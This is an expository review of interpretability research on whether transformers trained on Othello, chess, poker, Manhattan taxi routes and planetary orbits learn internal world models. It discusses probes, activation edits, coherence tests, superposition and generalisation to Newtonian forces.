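Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, which cover positions far less evenly than random games do. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had been trained on too little data. He trained two transformers, of 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. The transformers read each game one character at a time, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

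The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. None of 100 sampled games it played matched a training game by the tenth turn. Linear probes classified each square into one of thirteen states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes of an untrained network of the same size.

Karvonen intervened by finding a piece the network was about to move and subtracting that piece's direction from the activations. He then sampled five more moves and checked them against a board without the piece. In the larger network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

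This is a weaker test than the Othello edits, because the unedited network failed mostly by moving the missing piece, so an edit could score well just by discouraging those moves. But the edited network also moved other pieces onto the vacated square, which is legal only if the piece is gone. Such moves lowered its rate of legal moves on the original board to 85.4%. The edit was also imprecise, because removing one pawn made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

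Karvonen also looked for another hidden fact in networks trained on human games, the strength of the players. He first trained a probe to predict white's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings. A better test was to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. A probe on the larger trained network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for one on its untrained counterpart.

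He also obtained a direction for skill, in one version by taking the difference between the network's mean activations on 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. He then had the larger network play the chess program Stockfish at a weak setting. Subtracting the skill direction cut the network's win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the rate only to 72.3%. When games began with twenty random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. A plausible explanation is that random openings look like weak play, so a network trained to predict human moves continues with weak moves. If so, the network would be using an estimate of who produced the text as well as of the state of the game.

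### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters such as Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic set, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 synthetic games, they did so 34% to 77% of the time. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did no better than models trained only on Othello, and often did worse. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% even after training on the full set.

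To avoid relying on probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another. They took two models' final-layer activations, F₁ and F₂, on the same game and looked for a matrix W that makes WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. They then measured the cosine similarity between WF₁ and F₂, which is 100% when matching vectors point the same way. In one version they specified which positions matched, and in another the procedure had to infer the matches. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%.

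This evidence for an Othello world model is weaker in important ways than that from the earlier studies, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The measure compares models with each other and never with the true board, so two models that had learned the same shortcuts would also score highly. The models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games and predicted illegal moves about 15 to 38% of the time, so they did not share an accurate grasp of the rules. The study does show that high accuracy on legal moves isn't unique to one small network.

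### When part of the state is hidden

In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the board exactly. In poker, players cannot see one another's cards, so even a perfect predictor can only assign probabilities to the possible states. If h is the history so far and z is a possible state, including the hidden cards, the probability of the next token x is

p(x | h) = Σ p(x | z, h) p(z | h)

where the sum runs over every possible z. The last term, p(z | h), is called a belief state. In Othello it would be 1 for the actual board and 0 for every other.

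Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for such beliefs in a GPT-2-style network trained on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with about 98%. Another nonlinear probe predicted equity, the player's estimated chance of winning when the other players' cards are hidden. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

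The rank of a hand follows from cards already in the text, and the nonlinear probe read it very accurately from the first layer, so the probe may have combined the cards itself. The equity result is more relevant to belief, but a network could encode a rough measure of hand strength without representing the range of cards its opponents might hold. Probes alone can't show that the network uses either quantity. The simulated players were also simpler than real ones, and hands such as flushes appeared too rarely to test.

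### A bag of local rules

None of these experiments explains how a network computes the state of the board. In 2024, researchers tried to trace this process in Othello-GPT and concluded that the network probably uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board.

They gave the example of a single unit in an early layer. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a move to A4 often captures discs in that line. But the unit's effect doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to that part of the board, whereas a person who understood the capture rule would apply it to every line.

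The researchers found a similar arrangement in how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. About a thousand patterns of discs can make some move legal, and 610 units each detected patterns for one particular move almost perfectly. Switching off such units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected the others. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used an automated method to find many units that follow compact rules, and confirmed that editing them changes the output predictably. It also found more widely spread computation that did not reduce to such rules.

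In line with this account, Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network appears to use both its board and some shortcuts.

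One could object that a bag of local rules is not a world model. The main reply is that local rules can compute a board just as well as a single general procedure can. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the six Othello researchers, proposed in 2025 that a network uses a world model if its computation splits into two steps, one from the input to the state and one from the state to the output:

output = g(b(moves))

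Here b computes the board and g computes the legal moves on that board. The definition doesn't require either step to be short or elegant. The probes and edits are evidence that Othello-GPT contains something close to b's result and that this affects its output, even if hundreds of small rules produce that result.

The design of a transformer also makes a general procedure for tracking the board hard to learn. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, up to sixty times. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT has only eight layers and cannot repeatedly update a finished board. It has to work out the current board from all the moves in a few parallel steps, so a large set of local checks may be close to the best method.

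The objection weakens any claim that the network has learned the rules of the game in general form, but not the evidence that it represents the board. A collection of local rules could work nearly perfectly on ordinary games and still give wrong answers in positions where several of them fail at once.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such failures in chess. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available. A single counterexample shows that a network isn't sound, so they built opponents to find one.

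The 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, were trained using six collections of human, computer and random games and four training methods. Each network played black from 1,000 different openings. The strongest opponent, playing white, chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of its games against a network trained in the standard way on ten million random games. Against an opponent that moved at random, that network still made an illegal move in 67.3% of games, which shows how small error rates add up over a long game.

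A network trained on Karvonen's 16 million Lichess games at first seemed much more robust, with the strongest opponent succeeding in about 39% of games. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones, the success rate rose to 66.7% after twenty random moves and 86.4% after sixty. The network had apparently done well earlier partly by steering games towards positions like those in its training data.

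They also questioned whether the networks use the boards that probes find. Another opponent chose moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. Against the network trained on ten million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 54.1% of games, fewer than the random opponent did. Only 14% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. In most cases, the network chose an illegal move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out. Training networks to report the board as well as predict moves hardly improved their soundness.

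Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in the predictions of most of these networks. Their evidence is less conclusive here than their evidence of unsoundness, because their probes read only the last layer. Karvonen found the board most readable earlier, around layer 6 of 8 or layer 12 of 16. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board to choose a move, and the probe could be reading only what remains of it. Karvonen's edits changed the moves, which is more direct evidence that a network uses the board, although he edited different networks. Making the same edits at the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, in positions that produce illegal moves, could show whether the board has no influence on those moves or other rules override it.

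## Can a network give good directions from an incoherent map?

Networks trained on Othello and chess can make legal moves more than 99% of the time, but such a score can be weak evidence that a network represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified form of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and lines of four don't end the game. A move is illegal only if its column is already full.

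Suppose each of the seven columns can hold up to 1,000 discs, and a program picks columns at random without keeping any record of the game. Its move is certain to be legal unless some column is full. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001^7 possible positions, of which 1,000^7, or about 99.3%, have no full column. The program therefore gets a nearly perfect score with no information about the board.

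Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that identifies exactly which moves are legal next in every position has fully recovered the rules of its domain. But a network that is almost always right may not be close to recovering them, because different states can have the same legal moves for many turns. They give an example of two boards that share about 8.8 × 10^27 legal sequences of 29 moves.

### Compression and distinction

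Their own tests check more than the next move. They apply to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call a deterministic finite automaton. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that if two states in such a domain really differ, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

For example, suppose a smaller grid has columns that hold three discs each. One board has one disc in column 1, another has two discs there, and the other columns are empty. Every column is a legal next move on both boards. But column 1 has room for two more discs on the first board and only one on the second, so the sequences "1, 1" and "1, 2, 1" distinguish the boards because they are legal only on the first.

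A network gives every possible move some probability, so the tests need a cut-off above which a move counts as allowed by the network. Vafa and colleagues mostly used 1%.

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network should allow the same ones. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first sequence and check whether it also allows them after the second. The pair fails if any move in any continuation falls below the cut-off. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

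The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Let T be the shortest continuations that are truly legal after the first sequence but not after the second, and let N be the shortest ones that the network allows after the first but not after the second. The test gives two scores:

distinction recall = the share of T that the network allows after the first sequence and rejects after the second

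distinction precision = the share of N that is truly legal after the first sequence and illegal after the second

The random Connect-4 program allows every move on every board, so its distinction recall is 0. By the same definitions, it would get a perfect compression score because it treats all boards alike. A good compression score therefore means little without a good distinction score.

Compression is also a very strict test. Thirty continuations of sixty moves contain 1,800 moves, so if errors were independent, an error rate of about one move in 2,600 would make half of all pairs fail.

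### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that had learned to give directions. They converted taxi records into texts that give an origin and a destination, then compass moves such as "N" or "SW", then an end marker. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The texts never name the intersections along the way, so a network can learn the layout only from how the moves fit together.

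The researchers made three training sets. The first contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million trips. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks through the city. They trained transformers from scratch on each set and analysed the best model for each. The model trained on the shortest routes had 89.3 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

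All three networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes could also recover the taxi's current intersection from the last layer.

| Network | Legal next move | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
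| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The trained networks score almost equally well on the two older measures but very differently on the new ones. Some of the low distinction recall in the middle rows may come from the training data, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that isn't on a shortest route. This explanation doesn't apply to the compression scores, because two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination also have the same shortest continuation.

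The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. It passed every time when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move after each route, so the problem appeared only in longer continuations.

Its score of 0.50 also depends heavily on the cut-off. In a smaller run with a cut-off of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. With a cut-off of 10%, its compression score fell to 0.16. Vafa and colleagues say their conclusions hold at every setting. No network got a perfect set of scores at any setting, and the shortest-path network did badly on at least one measure at every cut-off they tried.

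The researchers drew a map from each network's directions to show what an incoherent map might look like. They kept the real intersections and added real streets wherever the directions followed them. When a route made an illegal turn, they added a false street up to half a mile long, chosen so that as much of the remaining route as possible would make sense. The map from the random-walk network had streets in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have to run above other streets.

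A few random errors could also put false streets on a map. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and corrupted randomly chosen moves, so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. The network's errors were therefore not just random, although the control doesn't show what kind of fault produced them.

Finally, they introduced detours by replacing the network's move, with a set probability at each step, with another legal one and letting the network continue from there. When they replaced 1% of moves at random, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, both networks trained on shortest routes produced valid routes less than a tenth of the time. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its moves were random detours, and 74% of the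 time when three-quarters were. When they instead replaced three-quarters of its moves with the legal moves it rated least likely, 51% of its routes were valid.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, reports that detours made all the navigation networks fail. It quotes Vafa saying that accuracy drops to 67% when 1% of streets close. That figure fits the shortest-path network, but the random-walk network lost no measurable accuracy at that rate. The researchers also replaced moves rather than closing streets.

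### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks. The network trained on human games scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on random synthetic games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. The human-games network also did worse with detours. With one random detour in every ten moves, it completed only 5% of its games legally, while the synthetic-games network completed at least 96% under every kind of detour the researchers tried.

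The synthetic-games result is good evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce something very close to a coherent world model, at least for a world of this size. It also suggests that the range of the training data matters a lot. Vafa, quoted by MIT, explains that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so training on random players' games exposes a network to the full set of possibilities.

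The last test gave seating puzzles to general-purpose chatbots, including Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But the researchers also gave it two lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each list. Its answers for the two lists matched throughout for only 21% of states.

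In the table of results, compression ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B, which conflicts with a statement in the paper that no model exceeded 40%. Distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are out of date.

They are also weaker evidence about world models than the taxi results. The researchers couldn't see the chatbots' probabilities, so they asked for judgements instead, on up to five further statements for each pair of lists. Suppose a chatbot tracked the arrangements correctly but made a careless error in 10% of its judgements. Two judgements would agree if both were right or both were wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. All five pairs would agree with probability 0.82^5, or about 0.37. A chatbot could therefore score 0.37 because of occasional careless errors, even if its picture of the seats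 was coherent.

### What the random-walk network has inside

The taxi tests use only the directions that the networks produce. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published an analysis of what happens inside the same random-walk network. They argue instead that the network has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position on it.

For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. On new rides, the directions at layer 18 of 48 identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Vafa's location probe had already done nearly as well, so this result alone doesn't answer the criticism, but edits provide stronger evidence.

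In these edits, the researchers chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to get there. They had the taxi arrive at X. Then they changed the activations h at layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the network uses this information, its next move should now be the one that leads from T to the destination. On 200 test scenes, this happened 93.0% of the time. It never happened without the edit, and it happened 8.0% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections. In the full set of scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

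A map needs streets connecting its places. Beckmann and colleagues trained one probe for each compass move to predict which intersection it would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. In another test, the researchers inserted a location, fed the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most, which was the correct one for 76.6% of streets. They trust this test less because, in a smaller network, its scores fell late in training while the probes and the network's driving kept improving.

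The locations also follow the city's geography. A linear readout predicted the latitude and longitude of new intersections with an R² of 0.988, although an untrained network of the same design gave about 0.5. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports linearly readable coordinates in the late layers of transformers trained to navigate small grids. Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the taxi network uses its coordinates.

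The network keeps a running record of where the taxi is. When the researchers erased location information from earlier positions in the text, on rides of about thirty moves, the accuracy of the current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the six most recent locations brought accuracy back to 91.7%. Erasing information about the earlier moves instead left it at 99.0%. So the network mostly updates its recent estimates rather than recalculating its position from the full list of turns.

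### A compass for the destination

The location directions mainly determine which moves are legal. They carry little information about which legal move leads towards the destination. The network gets that from what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass.

To find it, they sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They averaged the activations in each group, after removing most of the effect of the particular intersection, and combined the averages into two axes:

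v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

Here μ_b is the centred average for group b and θ_b is the bearing at the middle of that group. An activation's position along the two axes gives an angle. On new rides, this angle differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1°. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1°.

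Removing the compass left at least 99.5% of the network's moves legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random pair of axes instead had no effect.

The networks trained on shortest routes also have a usable compass, with median errors of 25.8° and 23.2° when the researchers steered them, even though their locations are hard to read. A network can therefore develop a general sense of direction without an accurate map.

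### How an accurate map can produce illegal turns

The network represents 4,516 intersections in a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation between them lies in 244 dimensions, so the intersections' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Packing more features into a set of activations than it has dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that strengthening one feature partly activates others. On average, the angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other intersection's direction is 48.1°.

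Suppose the network writes the true location with strength s, and another intersection's direction lies at an angle θ to it. The two readings are

true intersection: s + noise

other intersection: s · cos θ + noise

The wrong intersection has the higher reading when its noise exceeds the noise on the true one by more than s(1 − cos θ). With cos θ = 0.65 and s = 500, the difference in noise must exceed 175. If s drops to 250, a difference of 88 is enough.

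According to Beckmann and colleagues, this happens in Vafa's harder tests. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves on the trips used to draw the map, compared with 9 in ordinary training rides. On these trips, the taxi was often at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happens in training. In such states, the location signal weakens and the noise grows. They made up 5.4% of all states on these trips but produced 57.4% of the illegal turns.

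In 25% of the wrong turns, the highest reading belonged to a wrong intersection whose direction overlapped with the true one's. In 29%, it belonged to one whose direction had little or no overlap. In 24%, the true intersection had the highest reading, but the illegal move came from other intersections that were also active. Another 16% happened late in rides, when a signal to stop was active and the activations were unusually large.

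The researchers could produce such failures on purpose. When they weakened the location signal and added noise in states where the network had located the taxi correctly, the network began to make illegal moves. Removing the noise from failing states cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Most misreadings do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows. If the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east, and the reading slips to another corner with the same options, the next move will still be legal. The network can then use the taxi's recent locations to recover.

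In the reported results, 91% of intersections have directions closest to the average for their own set of legal moves. This figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection being compared. By a simpler measure, the single nearest direction belongs to an intersection with the same legal moves 61.0% of the time.

Packing by legal moves also fits the Connect-4 argument. Next-token training directly rewards a network for getting the next move right, which only requires separating places that differ in their legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues followed the training of a smaller random-walk network and found that information about legal moves mostly developed before information about location. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, the network's internal directions gave the complete set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections passed the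 90% test for location, compared with 99.6% by the end of training.

So the same tendency can be a shortcut early in training and a safeguard later. Vafa and other colleagues had noticed this tendency in 2025, in the study best known for its test on planetary orbits, and were more critical of it. Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest that it can exist alongside an accurate map, though a network that stopped at the early stage would have little more than the shortcut.

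### The compression score again

If the network loses track of the taxi's location during a long ride, compression should fall even when the network correctly places the taxi at the same location after both routes in a pair. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs, 94 of which failed the test. In all 94, the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes, so the errors began somewhere in the continuations.

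They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than sixty moves away. The starting locations were the same and almost always readable, so the drop has to come from the longer journey.

As a last check, they strengthened the location signal by adding the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the activations at layer 11 after every move.

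| Test of the random-walk network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that stopped at the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |

The later layers can evidently make good use of a correct location. But the researchers supplied that location from outside the network, by following the real moves on the real map. Even with that help, about three pairs in ten failed.

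Part of the disagreement is over what counts as having a world model. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered Manhattan only if its output allows every legal route and no illegal one. The random-walk network fails that test whatever is inside it. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the network represents the city and uses that representation. Both groups can be right. Someone who relies on the directions will care mostly about the output test, but the representation test is more informative about whether next-token training produces internal models. On that question, I would give the location edits more weight than the reconstructed map.

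### What the reply leaves standing

The reanalysis supports a coherent map in only one of the three networks. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test for location in the shortest-path network, and 17.1% did in the network trained with imitation traffic. The street probes were right 23.5% of the time in the first and 12.2% in the second. Vafa's probe had found the location in the shortest-path network with 91% accuracy, and a linear probe that Beckmann and colleagues trained in a separate experiment reached 92.3%. But edits along that linear probe's directions produced the predicted move in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 2.5% without an edit. The network encodes the location but seems to make limited use of it in the form the probe detects.

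This same network found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. The evidence so far suggests that a network can give excellent directions from an incoherent map, as long as the trips resemble those it trained on and nobody forces it off its route.

Even for the random-walk network, unusually distant destinations can't explain all of Vafa's evidence. Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from trips sampled in the same way as the training rides, where more than 95% of routes were valid, and these maps had impossible streets too. But the maps combined 50,000 rides and kept the errors as permanent streets, so a failure in 1% of rides could be enough to add hundreds of false streets.

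The two papers also report different detour results. With three-quarters of moves replaced by the least likely legal ones, Vafa and colleagues report 51% valid routes, while Beckmann and colleagues report a baseline of 63.1%, which rises to 71.9%. Because the protocols differ, the 71.9% is comparable only with the 63.1% baseline. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026.

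### Training a network to predict its own next state

The random-walk network may also have been trained too briefly. It went through its data once, and Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that performance was still improving at the end of that pass. They trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes, and tried a change to the training objective that might produce a better map.

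An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has no particular need to gather everything relevant about the past in one place. Next-latent prediction adds a reason to do so. Let h_t be the network's final-layer activations at position t, and x_{t+1} the token that comes next. A small additional network, f, has to predict the next activations from these two alone:

ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})

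Training penalises the distance between this prediction and the real h_{t+1}, in addition to the usual penalty for mispredicting tokens. In the taxi case, the activations at one corner plus the move "N" should be enough to predict the activations at the next corner. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction were perfect, h_t would contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. It would then be a belief state in the sense used for poker. The model needs the additional network only during training.

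With this objective, compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of routes that were valid with 75% random detours rose from 85% to 95%. The reconstructed map had fewer false streets. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95% with detours, with a compression score of 0.64, so the detour gain isn't specific to this method.

When Beckmann and colleagues tested the released networks with Vafa's original code, they found a smaller gain in compression, from 0.523 to 0.556. The clearest improvement was in the accuracy of their street probes, which rose from 81.9% to 94.8%. The network also made fewer location errors on long trips, at 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%. Both networks made fewer illegal turns than the original random-walk network, which is over ten times their size by a rough count of layers and widths. However, they were also trained for longer, so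 it is hard to say why they did better.

Teoh and colleagues found mixed results on tasks other than navigating Manhattan. On a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by applying basic arithmetic to a few given numbers, next-latent prediction raised accuracy from 33.1% to as much as 58.7%. In 1.3-billion-parameter language models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, it raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and it made next-token prediction slightly worse.

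## Does a network that predicts orbits learn the law of gravity?

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

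Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity or only regularities in the orbits, like those Kepler described. The taxi tests examined how networks performed the task they were trained for. Here, the researchers gave the network a new task and examined how it generalised from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to generalise beyond the examples it has seen. If a network has learned to describe a solar system by masses, positions and velocities, its predictions of a new quantity should depend on those.

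### How the test works

Researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. They then invent a quantity that depends only on the state and fine-tune the network, or train it a little further, on a few examples of that quantity. Next, they record the network's predictions for other inputs. The result for one quantity is weak evidence, because there may be several legitimate ways to extrapolate it. So they repeat the process with many quantities, starting from the original network each time.

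In the simplest version, the quantity is a 0 or a 1 that the researchers assign to each state at random. Two scores then summarise the predictions across all the repetitions:

R-IB = the share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that receive the same prediction

For example, suppose a marker starts at position 1 on a line and can move right (R) or stay (S). The inputs "R" and "RS" both leave it at position 2, while "RR" and "RRS" leave it at position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions. Suppose the network wrongly groups inputs by length, giving the three shorter ones the label of position 2 and only "RRS" the label of position 3.

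| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | R | RS | RR | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"R" and "RS" match in all four rows, and "RR" and "RRS" match in two, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. The four pairs with different positions give sixteen comparisons, and twelve of them match, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

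A network that based its answers on position would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because random labels match half the time. A network that gave every input the same answer would also get an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores in their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the orbit experiment, they simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, leaving out the planets' tiny pull on one another. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

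On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that keeps each planet at its last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then invented 100 quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers that describe a planet's state, and fine-tuned copies of the network to predict them, using 100 examples per quantity. The copies extrapolated badly. They often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

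The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. By comparison, an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true state and copies from the two most similar labelled cases, predicted the forces well.

To find out what law the network might be following, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. The oracle's predictions yielded Newton's law every time. The network's yielded a different formula for each sample, including

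F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas omit the distance r, so they would keep the force on a planet constant throughout its orbit. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any data, and all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. The formulas may differ only because no simple formula fits the network's predictions.

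The oracle also had an advantage because it was given the masses, while the network had to infer their effect from two labelled forces per test system. Force is proportional to mass, and the simulated masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000. Yet an orbit reveals very little about a planet's mass, since a light planet and a heavy one that start from the same place at the same velocity follow almost the same path.

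Unknown masses can't explain the whole failure, though. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal both masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/e^r. This force correctly weakens with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

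The researchers tried a smaller version of the test on three general-purpose 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Anyone who recognised gravity would need only one constant to calculate them, F × r², which is about 0.0212 in the published example. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again found wrong formulas, though simpler ones. These models can state Newton's law, so the test shows only that they failed to recognise a case of it from the numbers. The test covered five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the three it used.

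### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The same study applied the two scores to movement along a line of up to five positions and to Othello. It compared transformers with four designs that process a sequence step by step. After training, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in both domains.

On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The best of the other designs, an older one called an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

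Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line, for instance, all allow a move in either direction. They split D-IB into one score for pairs of states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, and the first score was also lower for all five designs in both domains. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

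So the networks do tend to group boards by their legal moves, although a score of 0.46 means they still partly distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. The random-walk taxi network has the same tendency and an accurate map, so the tendency alone doesn't rule out a world model.

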